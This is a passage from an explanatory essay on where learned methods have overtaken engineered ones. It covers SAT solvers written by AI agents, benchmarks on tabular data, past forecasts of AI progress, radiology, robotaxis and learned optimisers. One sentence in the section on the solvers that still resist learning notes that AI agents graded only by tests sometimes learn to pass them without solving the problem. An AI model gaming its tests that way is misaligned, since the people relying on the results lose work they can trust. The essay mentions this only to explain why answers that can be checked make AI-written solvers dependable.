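| Worse and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

The few ties in performance count as better if the network was cheaper and as worse if it cost more.

Neural networks were usually more accurate than statistical methods but took about ten times as long to train on average. In nearly a quarter of cases, they were both less accurate and slower to train. One network predicted the heat given off by spent nuclear fuel with an average error of 5.56, compared with 4.28 for a statistical method, and took about 32 times as long to train.

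Neural networks did better than standard scientific computing methods in slightly under half of the cases, but they nearly always needed less computation, by a factor of about 600 on average. For example, a network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times as fast as the standard method, but its average error was 22%, compared with 18%. The factor of 600 is rough because fewer than half of the cases had figures for computation.

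Neural networks have improved most against simulations. They both performed better and used fewer resources in 22% of cases before 2012, 31% in 2016–2019 and 50% in 2020–2024. Their record against statistical methods has hardly changed in the last decade. They both performed worse and used more resources in 22% of cases in 2016–2019 and 23% in 2020–2024.

The field matters too. In the earth and space sciences, which include weather forecasting, networks performed better and used fewer resources in 38% of cases. In physics, chemistry and related fields, they did both in only 22%, although they were compared with almost the same mix of statistical and simulation methods. Networks did worst in engineering, where 39% performed worse and used more resources, but the sample contains only 59 engineering cases.

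Manso and colleagues also found 79 cases in which researchers added a network to an existing method instead of replacing it. About 70% of these combinations performed better than the original method and needed less computation. Researchers probably add networks where they already know one step is slow, so a hybrid may not be the better choice everywhere.

Published comparisons are a skewed sample. Fields that rarely compare methods or report how much computation they use hardly appear in it. Each paper supplied about nine comparisons on average, so a few long papers can strongly affect the results. Many researchers who publish such comparisons are also promoting a new network, and they may have tuned it more carefully than the older method. If so, networks perform somewhat worse against older methods than the table suggests.

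Most "traditional statistics" methods are learned, because training sets their parameters. The 825 cases in the first column therefore mostly show one learned method replacing another, rather than a crossover from engineered to learned methods. The 297 cases in the second column are closer to the crossovers in chess or weather.

### Boosted trees and tabular data

For years, the usual choice for data in rows and columns, such as patient records or loan applications, was the boosted decision tree. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. Boosting trains many small trees in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree predicts a rent of 900 euros for a flat that costs 1,000, the next tree is trained to predict the missing 100, and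 the program adds up the results.

In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Tabular Data?* Three years later, tree-based models had lost most of their lead. For the benchmark *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. They rejected the others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or a task that nobody would need to solve in practice. Twelve of the 47 datasets in the 2022 paper's benchmark met their criteria.

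Erickson and colleagues compared 16 methods on tables with 500 to 250,000 training rows. They tried up to 200 settings for most methods, then combined the predictions of several differently tuned versions of the same method. When tuned and combined this way, the best deep networks equalled or beat boosted trees. The 2022 benchmark included tuning but not the combining step. As in translation, when the new method caught up depends partly on how well people knew how to use it.

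*TabArena* also included three models pretrained on many other tables. Such a model takes the labelled rows of a new table as input, together with the rows it has to predict, and predicts them without further training. These models led on small datasets, even without tuning. Scarce data usually favours the older method, but it didn't here because a pretrained model doesn't have to learn everything from the new table.

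Large tables are harder for pretrained models. TabPFNv2, one of the pretrained models in *TabArena*, accepts at most 10,000 training rows. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, including kinds that most benchmarks leave out. Freely available pretrained models matched or beat the others on tables with up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional deep networks were clearly ahead on larger tables and on grouped data, where several rows belong together, such as repeated visits by one patient, and the model has to make predictions for patients it has never seen. Purucker and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks consist mostly of tasks on which pretrained models already do well.

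Deep networks have only partly replaced boosted trees on tabular data, and this isn't a shift from engineering to learning, because boosted trees are also learned. People favoured them because they worked well on modest amounts of data. The engineering is mostly in the choice of columns, such as a patient's blood pressure or the number of days since a customer's last purchase. A deep network trained on the same table starts from the same human choices.

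### How a SAT solver works

Solvers for *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT) are still engineered rather than learned. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. The solver must find values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuits and software, and many other problems can be rewritten as SAT problems.

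Suppose a host has three rules for a dinner:

- If Ann comes, Ben comes.
- If Ben and Cara both come, Dan comes.
- If Ben and Cara both come, Dan stays away.

A solver might first guess that Ann comes, which means Ben does too. If it then guesses that Cara comes, Dan has to both come and stay away. A simple solver would undo the last guess and carry on. A solver that uses *conflict-driven clause learning* traces the contradiction back through the rules, finds that Ben and Cara cause it even without Ann, and adds a rule that they can't both come. That rule applies throughout the search, so the solver doesn't run into the same contradiction again.

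Despite its name, clause learning is an engineered method under the definition used here. The solver deduces new rules from the formula it is solving, using a procedure its designers wrote. They also wrote the heuristics that decide which variable to guess next, when to restart the search and which new rules to discard. Researchers have refined these choices since around 2000, largely through a regular competition.

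### Neural networks on random formulas

Some researchers have trained neural networks to solve SAT problems directly. A *graph neural network* stores a set of numbers for each variable and each clause. In every round, the network updates each variable's numbers using those of the clauses it appears in, and each clause's numbers using those of its variables. After many rounds, the program reads off a true or false value for each variable.

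In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared graph neural networks with classical methods on four types of random problem. Two were SAT formulas with three or four variables per clause, and two were graph colouring problems, in which a program has to colour a set of points so that no two linked points match. The table gives the share of solvable problems that each method solved, where a problem counts as solvable if at least one method in the study solved it.

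| Method | Type | SAT, 3 per clause | SAT, 4 per clause | 3 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | Network | 84.5% | 47.5% | – | – |
| QuerySAT | Network | 92.4% | 66.6% | 63.2% | 39.3% |
| rPI-GNN | Network | – | – | 92.5% | 68.7% |
| Simulated annealing | Classical | 98.8% | 82.6% | 90.3% | 74.5% |
| Focused Metropolis search | Classical | over 99.9% | 95.2% | over 99.9% | 80.7% |

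The best classical method, focused Metropolis search, is fairly simple. It assigns random values to the variables, then repeatedly picks a variable in an unsatisfied clause and either flips it or leaves it alone. It won on all four problem types, and its lead over the best network was larger on the two harder ones.

These results are for problems with at most 256 variables or points, the largest size in the networks' training data. On bigger problems the networks fell further behind. Random formulas become harder as they gain clauses, and large ones with four variables per clause almost never have a solution above about 9.93 clauses per variable. Skenderi and colleagues estimate that focused Metropolis search still finds solutions in very large formulas up to 9.8 clauses per variable. QuerySAT finds them only up to about 9.1, and NeuroSAT only up to 8.1 or lower.

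The study tested well-known network designs, and newer ones might do better. It also left out classical solvers that use clause learning, so it doesn't show how networks would compare with the best solvers on formulas from industry. Those formulas have a lot of structure that random ones lack, and clause-learning solvers can exploit it.

### AI that rewrites the heuristics

Language models have had more success by writing code for the solver. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoModSAT, a system in which a language model could rewrite seven functions of a clause-learning solver. The system tested each new version on a set of similar formulas, kept the improvements and prompted the model for more, up to 50 times.

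One of the functions it rewrote decides when to restart the search. The new version keeps a short-term and a long-term running average of how complicated recent contradictions have been. If the short-term average is more than 1.2 times the long-term one, the solver restarts completely. If the ratio is between 1 and 1.2, it restarts but keeps part of its work.

People can read and change this rule, just as they can Stockfish's bonus for passed pawns. A learned model did some of the programmer's work by writing part of the solver, but the finished program is still engineered in form. It contains no neural network and still solves formulas by clause learning. The numbers in such rules can be hard to justify, though, and Sun and colleagues warn that some are just what the model happened to write.

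On 11 sets of formulas, *AutoModSAT* improved on leading solvers by more than 30% on average. Its predecessor, *AutoSAT*, had beaten one of them, Kissat, on only 4 of 19 sets. The comparison was closer when Sun and colleagues also tuned the other solvers' settings automatically, but *AutoModSAT* still did best on 8 of the 11 sets. On one set of puzzles, tuned Kissat won easily. Most of Kissat's gain from tuning came from switching off two steps that simplify a formula before the search, which *AutoModSAT* could not control. *AutoModSAT*'s heuristics also carried over poorly from one kind of formula to another.

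### Who built the 2025 winner?

A more ambitious system, SATLUTION, rewrote whole solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one agent planned a change and another wrote the code. The system then ran the new solver on the 2024 competition's formulas and checked its answers. It rejected 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, 4 that failed the correctness checks and 9 that were much slower. After about 50 cycles, its solver overtook the 2025 winner on the 2024 formulas, and it continued to improve until the 70th and last cycle. Agents did worse without an initial set of human-written rules.

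Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition, which the agents hadn't seen. Their best solver solved 347, compared with 334 for the official winner. They ran the solvers on their own computers, where the older ones did slightly better than in the competition itself. The winner, for example, had officially solved 327, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025).

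Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human-designed solvers, but AI had also helped write the winner. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winner's developers used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to suggest new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. In a version of Kissat, the models changed one function that helps the solver choose between search heuristics each time it restarts. The runner-up came from Kissat's own developers and solved 331 formulas in Yu and colleagues' test. If the runner-up contained no AI-written code, SATLUTION's lead over human programmers was 16 formulas.

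The winner's lead came from satisfiable formulas. In the official results, it solved 173 of them, ten more than the runner-up. It also solved 154 unsatisfiable formulas, but the best solver on those solved 161. A change to one heuristic had made the winner much better at finding solutions, but other solvers were still better at proving that none existed.

### Specialised solvers in 2026

In 2026 AI agents began to write solvers from scratch. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, divided the community's collection of benchmark formulas into 189 families by origin and asked an agent to write a separate solver for each. The agent could test its work on 80% of a family's formulas, and the final test used the other 20%. On average, a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to write, so the whole set cost about $7,000.

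Many of these solvers don't use clause learning. One handles a family of formulas that ask whether a certain number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking one another. Each formula encodes the chessboard as thousands of true-or-false conditions. Unlike a general solver, the specialised solver detects the original puzzle in these conditions and counts the rooks and rows, which shows at once that the rooks don't fit.

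Green and colleagues compared each specialist with the best of four past competition winners on the same family. The specialist did at least as well in 64% of families and was about five times as fast on average, including the time to check its answers.

A general solver built from more than a hundred early specialist solvers won what Green and colleagues call the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. This was probably the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since another program won the main track overall. *Our FLoC 2026*, by the research group SAtRes (2026), reports that the overall winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 formulas. This program combines Kissat with Satsuma, which looks for symmetries in a formula so that the solver doesn't search equivalent cases separately. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the winning program's code.

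Agents have made similar progress on SMT solvers, which extend SAT with arithmetic and other theories so formulas can include conditions such as x + y ≤ 6. In March, *LLM2SMT* (2026) presented an agent-written solver that solved nearly as many problems as two established solvers, though in only one theory. By September, a solver described in *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (Janota and Jakubův, 2026) had beaten the winner of that year's competition in linear arithmetic.

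Agents wrote all 35,000 lines of Janota and Jakubův's solver, under instructions not to look at other solvers' code. People still chose the next target, suggested research papers and corrected the agent when it ignored parts of them. The program also relies on an existing SAT solver for the purely logical steps. At first the program was weaker than the two best competitors, but an automatic search over 11 of its settings put it ahead of both, much as tuning had once improved hand-written chess evaluation. With a time limit of 30 seconds, most of its gain over the best competitor came from a single family of problems, so its lead may be less general than the overall result suggests.

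### Answers that need a proof

An engineer who has simplified a circuit can use a SAT solver to check that it still behaves like the original. The solver looks for an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. If it finds one, the engineer can try it and see the fault. If it reports that no such input exists, the engineer needs a reason to believe the result, because a missed fault could end up in every chip, and 99% accuracy from a neural network isn't reason enough.

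Competition solvers therefore have to prove such answers. They write out their deductions in a standard format, and a separate program checks every step. People have mathematically proved the final checkers correct. Codel and colleagues explain that in 2025 the organisers counted an unsatisfiable formula as unsolved if the checker ran out of time, and disqualified solvers that gave wrong answers. The 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Output Format* again require a proof from every main-track entrant.

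Such guarantees take time. SAtRes entered two versions of its solver in the 2026 competition's parallel track, where each program could use 32 processor cores. One version won, while the other, which checked its proofs as it ran, performed much worse. In Green and colleagues' test, checking reduced the specialists' average advantage from a factor of 12 to a factor of 5. Someone verifying a circuit usually can't skip the checking, though a user who needs only a likely answer can.

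A network can still guide the search for a proof, since a bad suggestion only slows the search. The requirement therefore does more to keep learned methods out of the solver's deductive part than out of its heuristics. AI-written code has brought gains in both parts, because the checker doesn't depend on who wrote the solver.

### What the holdouts have in common

Engineered methods remain strongest on problems that can be specified exactly. A SAT formula states the whole problem, whereas an engineer can describe only part of what matters in a photograph or a recording of speech. People don't know the quickest way to search for a solution to the formula, which is why better heuristics help so much.

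Chess and Go have exact rules, yet learned evaluation replaced engineered evaluation in both, so an exact specification isn't enough to keep engineered methods ahead. A network's evaluation of a position can be slightly wrong and still lead to a good move, whereas one wrong step invalidates a proof. The logical part of a SAT solver therefore can't rely on the approximate knowledge that works in those games.

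When answers are easy to check, people can trust an engineered method, but AI can also improve it more easily. Agents that only have to pass a set of tests sometimes learn to pass them without solving the problem. With SAT, a wrong answer fails the check, so an agent can try hundreds of strange programs without anyone having to trust them. Green and colleagues expect the same approach to work wherever inputs vary, speed is measurable and results are easy to check. They give operating systems as a harder case, because it is hard to check whether a new one is correct.

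Scarce data protects engineered and classical methods the least of the four conditions. It long favoured simple statistical methods, and it may help explain the poor record of networks in parts of engineering and medicine. But a pretrained model can bring in knowledge from elsewhere, as the results on small tables show. A requirement for proof is harder to get around, even when an AI agent writes the solver. The agent behind *LLM2SMT* could write a competitive solver, but it needed a lot of human help to produce proofs the checker would accept, and it still failed on some problems.

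## Can the date of a crossover be predicted in advance?

People often use past crossovers to argue that learned methods will take over whichever field comes next. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Learned methods overtook engineered ones in many fields.
2. They did so because compute and data grew, and both are still growing.
3. Learned methods will therefore overtake engineered ones in the next field too.

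### Objections and replies

The first premise depends on who chooses the examples. Sutton used chess, Go, speech and vision. Nielsen answers with operating systems and pocket calculators, which nobody builds with deep learning, and with factoring whole numbers, where better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips. A defender might exclude these as not being AI problems, but Nielsen thinks this amounts to defining AI as whatever hand-written methods do badly, in which case we can't use the premise to predict anything about a new field. A fairer test would use a list not chosen for its outcomes. Manso and colleagues' collection of published comparisons comes closest, and in it neural networks didn't reliably beat simulations.

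Breunig (2025) argues in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* that growing compute also doesn't supply missing data or a clear goal. He is responding to Ethan Mollick, who studies organisations and had suggested that AI agents might learn a company's work from examples of good results, without anyone describing its procedures. Breunig replies that most companies struggle to say what a good result is, and that people game the targets companies do set. Office work often lacks a clear measure of success like the winner of a chess game or the correct transcript of a recording. A goal is harder to supply than data because people have to agree on it, whereas self-play produced data for Go and pretrained models now bring outside knowledge to small tabular datasets.

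Growth in compute may itself slow. An essay on Econlib points to limits on energy and data. One reader replied in February 2026 that, according to the research group Epoch AI, scaling could continue at its recent pace through 2030.

Even if both premises hold, they don't establish when the crossover will happen. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, someone who bet on it then would have waited two decades to be proved right. The crossing-curve formula can in principle predict the date, but only if someone has measured the learned method's exponent and floor well.

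A crossover might also stop halfway and leave a lasting hybrid. Breunig's example is Stockfish, which put a small network inside a conventional chess program. Stockfish only partly supports the objection, because its developers later dropped the hand-written evaluation, though they kept the search. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende, quoted by Nielsen, thinks the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. He gave protein folding as a field that had advanced by combining learning with knowledge such as symmetries. AlphaFold 3 later dropped built-in rotational symmetry, so even precise knowledge may eventually be removed.

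### Signs visible beforehand

Earlier crossovers suggest four signs that a forecaster could look for in a particular field instead: the engineered method's gains are shrinking, it already contains a learned component, the learned method improves steadily with scale, and researchers trust a common measure of performance.

The table shows whether these signs were present for Go in 2014, less than two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and for radiology in 2017. AI still hasn't replaced radiologists, and that failure is well documented, although replacing them would not strictly be a crossover because the incumbent is human judgement. The radiology evidence comes from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

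| Sign | Go, 2014 | Radiology, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's gains shrinking | No; programs still gained about a stone a year | Probably; doctors' accuracy changes slowly |
| Learned part inside | No; researchers were only starting to train deep networks to choose moves | Yes; early detection software assisted with about 74% of US mammograms by 2010 |
| Steady improvement with scale | Yes; deeper networks predicted more expert moves | Unclear; one network trained on over 100,000 X-rays beat radiologists at detecting pneumonia |
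| Trusted measure | Yes; games against people and programs | Yes; tests on stored images |

The four signs favoured radiology over Go. Two of them were wrong as forecasts of replacement in Go. Three were wrong in radiology, and the fourth was inconclusive. The radiology signs did well as forecasts of parity on a narrow test, because the pneumonia network had already achieved it.

Mammography shows how a trusted measure can mislead. In trials in the 1990s, doctors with detection software found cancers more accurately than doctors without it, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998. A later study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. A separate study of 27 mammogram readers found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and on real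 patients. A measure is therefore much better evidence if someone has checked it against ordinary use.

The seven fields compared here give a rough idea of how often each sign fails. A neural network inside the incumbent system gave useful warning in translation and protein structure. It gave no warning in chess, Go, image classification or weather, and in speech it came decades too early, so this sign failed in five of the seven fields. Shrinking gains preceded the switch in protein structure and, less clearly, in speech. Gains didn't shrink beforehand in chess, Go or weather, and the records for images and translation are too short or patchy to tell.

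Steady improvement with scale is more useful because a forecaster can extrapolate it, but few fields had a published curve before parity. Koehn and Knowles measured one for translation a year after neural systems had won at WMT. Extrapolating can also mislead, since Deep Speech gained a lot from more data, yet hybrids still led five years later. All seven fields had a trusted measure, often for decades, so having one helps little in predicting the date.

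### Forecasts of parity

In May 2014 a Wired reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who had named Monte Carlo tree search, when a machine would beat a top Go player without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. The reporter thought even that might be too optimistic. Under *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quotes the article at length, one reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, but didn't expect such a program to match the best ones. AlphaGo, which used both, beat Fan Hui 17 months later.

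Coulom's estimate was common. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* both reported in 2016 that people had thought such a win was about a decade away. A simple calculation would have come closer. In 2014, programs needed a head start of about four stones against a professional, and they were gaining about one stone a year, which points to 2018.

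In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, also estimated that a program would beat the best Go players in about ten years, and he was only about a year off. But he preferred alpha-beta search and doubted that Monte Carlo techniques, which AlphaGo relied on, would matter much in such a program.

The broadest set of forecasts comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translation by 2024, at high-school essays by 2026, at driving a truck by 2027 and at retail work by 2031. For narrower tasks, they estimated when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a suitable system within a year if it chose to, so those answers don't predict when anyone would use such a system.

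Levermore (2023) scored 32 of the narrower forecasts. AI had reached 10 of the milestones by February 2023, compared with about 9 expected from the researchers' probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.21, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if every predicted timeline had been 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 if every one had been 1.5 times shorter.

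The good total hides large errors in both directions.

| Milestone | Median date for an even chance | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | No |
| Translate as well as bilingual people | 2023 | No |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Yes |
| Generate video from a photograph | 2026 | Yes |
| Win the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | No |

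Levermore found that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Since 2023, progress in mathematics has been far faster than the last date in the table implies.

Some of the scoring is a matter of judgement. Levermore counted high marks for a school essay as not yet achieved, while Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which judged the survey "just right" overall, says that AI had started writing such essays the year before. The wording of a question also affects the answer. Researchers gave a median of ten years when asked how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of being able to write a top-forty song, but a median probability of 27.5% when asked how likely this was within ten years.

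Later rounds of the survey don't show clear improvement. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in the 2019 round, one group of nine researchers gave a median of ten years for human-level translation, with answers from 1 to 200 years. That moved the predicted date from 2023 to 2029, though nine people are too few to show a trend. After the 2022 round, a commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's post, complained that ChatGPT had reached within months several milestones that experts had predicted were five years away.

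### Forecasts of use

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most. Instead, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 job postings in May 2026. Radiologists were still in demand that November, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

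Hinton clarified in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. On that reading, his prediction was partly right but early. The pneumonia network appeared in 2017, and companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. But Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of 50 difficult cases, radiologists diagnosed 79% of the CT scans correctly, while GPT-5, a general model, diagnosed 22%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so that gap may have narrowed.

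The larger error was to treat reading images as the whole job. A 2012 study in three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, though the share is probably higher for the many who now work remotely. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation, and malpractice insurers often don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Faster reading can also increase demand. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals went digital.

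Some hospital managers think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. If Katz is right, a change in payment rules could affect the date of the crossover more than a better network would.

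Driverless cars also took longer than many people expected. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that in 2018 people worried that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Brooks published his own dated predictions in January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Many readers thought them very pessimistic, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall. He thinks people go wrong by assuming that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment all move at the same speed.

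The meaning of the forecast also changed. "Self-driving" once meant a private car that could take its owner anywhere, but now usually means a taxi service. Cruise, the first leading service, stopped operating in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, closed it a year later. Sceptics were then too pessimistic. In the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), Brooks warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon, but it didn't.

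By September 2026, Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1.53 million rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo still drove seven times as many miles nationally (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

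Waymo's fleet is still small, at roughly 4,000 cars, though *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a reported plan to make it five times as large. The cars also still depend on remote staff, who helped about four times per 100 rides in California between July and September. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at unlit traffic lights that some blocked intersections while they waited. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether such services make money, and therefore how far they spread.

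## Which hand-designed parts of current AI systems will be learned next?

A language model gets its weights from training, but people still design much of the system around them. They decide how to split text into pieces, how to adjust the weights after each batch of examples, which texts to train on and what counts as a good answer. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser, people also write the program that runs it.

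Training could replace each of these parts with learned weights, as happened to Stockfish's evaluation function. Or an AI agent could write a better version as ordinary code, as agents have done for SAT solvers, in which case the part would stay engineered.

### Tokenisers

A tokeniser cuts text into the pieces, called tokens, that a language model reads and writes. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes (an English letter takes one byte), finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new piece. It repeats this until it has tens of thousands of pieces, so many common words become a single piece. The vocabulary comes from data, but the merging rule isn't based on what would help the model. As *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out, the model can't revise the vocabulary later.

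A model can instead read bytes directly. A typical token holds about four bytes, so a byte model processes about four times as many positions for the same text. The Byte Latent Transformer reduces this computation with a few small layers that group the bytes into chunks of varying length. A larger network processes the chunks, and more small layers turn the result back into bytes. H-Net, a related design, learns where to cut the text as part of its training.

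Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, tested whether ordinary transformers could work without such special layers. Their byte models predicted text better than tokenised models with the same number of weights, but always worse than tokenised models trained with the same compute. Much of the byte models' advantage at equal size seems to come from extra computation, because it mostly disappeared when the tokenised models passed each text through their layers four times. The byte models also had two training aids that the tokenised models lacked.

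Byte models are much better at spelling than tokenised models. On a test of manipulating letters and words, Wang and colleagues' largest byte model scored 99.9% and its tokenised counterpart 80.8%. Results on other tasks are mixed. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* compared models with 350 million weights. The byte model did better on a test of character manipulation, the tokenised model did better on a factual recall test and two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the other tasks. The scoring method can also reverse a result. One tokenised model scored 0.600 bits per byte on computer code (lower is better), clearly ahead of the model it was compared with, but it appeared to be behind when it was scored on passages longer than those it was trained on, where it got 0.843.

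Byte models seem to learn something like tokenisation on their own. When Wang and colleagues' model copied a string of words without spaces, its middle layers attended mostly to the ends of word-like chunks. The researchers then made 7 of its 28 layers work only on summaries of such chunks, and the model did almost as well without retraining. The main obstacle for byte models is therefore the extra computation that longer sequences require.

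### Optimisers and learning-rate schedules

After each batch of training examples, the program computes a gradient g for every weight, which shows how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The *optimiser* turns gradients into new weights. The usual one, AdamW, works roughly like this, with the settings from *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026):

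m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

v ← 0.98 · v + 0.02 · g²

w ← w − η · (m / √v + 0.1 · w)

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Dividing m by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients, and the last term pulls every weight w towards zero. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. It follows a schedule that people also choose, and it often rises at first, stays level and then falls. The researchers who chose those settings still had to try several peak learning rates for every combination of model size, amount of data and optimiser. Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser, adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once so that a few directions don't dominate the change.

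A learned optimiser replaces the last formula with a small neural network. Researchers use this network to train many other networks, then adjust it so that those networks end up with lower errors. *PyLO* (2025) reports tests in which VeLO, a learned optimiser, was competitive with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and sometimes better. Another, μLO, became unstable early in training, probably because it had learned only from short training runs.

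Newer learned optimisers have roughly caught up with Muon on small language models. *Celo2* (2026) reports a final loss of 3.35588 for its optimiser and 3.35636 for a tuned Muon. But Celo2 needed a hand-chosen multiplier of 0.2 to reach that loss. Without it, the loss was 3.36785. Both optimisers used a hand-written schedule. A later version, described in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), beat AdamW on every task and had a lower loss than Muon at two sizes of language model.

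These results are impressive because the later version had learned only from four simple image tasks, using networks with a single layer 32 units wide. Its developers tested it on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, far smaller than the leading language models. Measuring how well an optimiser works even once takes a whole training run, so researchers train learned optimisers on tiny networks and hope that the resulting rule also works on larger ones. Hand-designed optimisers are also still improving. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) presents two hand-designed variants of Muon that beat the original at all three model sizes in one set of tests.

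### Update rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how a program changes after it sees the results of its actions. NeuroChess used temporal difference learning, one of the best-known rules. In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues wrote in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that it was still an open question whether a program could discover alternatives to such basic ideas.

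Five years later, DeepMind's DiscoRL did so (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). Besides the probability of each action, the agent's network produces extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies. A second network, which is the update rule, uses what happened next to set a target for each output, and the agent trains towards these targets. DeepMind trained the second network to increase the reward earned by the agents it trained. Some of the extra predictions came to signal upcoming large rewards or how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions.

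DeepMind discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. Its average score on those games, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 13.86 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), this beat the earlier hand-designed rules. Disco57 also worked on games that weren't used to discover it, including NetHack, and a version discovered using a more varied set of games did even better.

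A game supplies a score automatically, and an agent can play it millions of times. To discover a rule for language models in the same way, researchers would have to train many language models, which would bring the same expense as with learned optimisers.

### Architectures and training recipes

People also write the code, known as the *recipe*, that defines a network and its training. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets an AI agent improve this code. Fortune (2026) describes its three main parts: a single file the agent may change, a single number to improve, and a time limit for each experiment. The agent edits the file, trains a small model and keeps the change if the number improves.

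Karpathy ran an AI agent on nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. In two days, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that one improvement fixed an oversight in the regularisation that people had missed. The original GPT-2 took 168 hours to train, so people and better chips had already saved far more time than the agent did, but over seven years.

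The agent found its changes on a 12-layer model, and gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that they also improved a 24-layer model. That is still much smaller than a leading model. The Evolved Transformer, also found by automated search, outperformed the standard design at smaller sizes but not at the largest.

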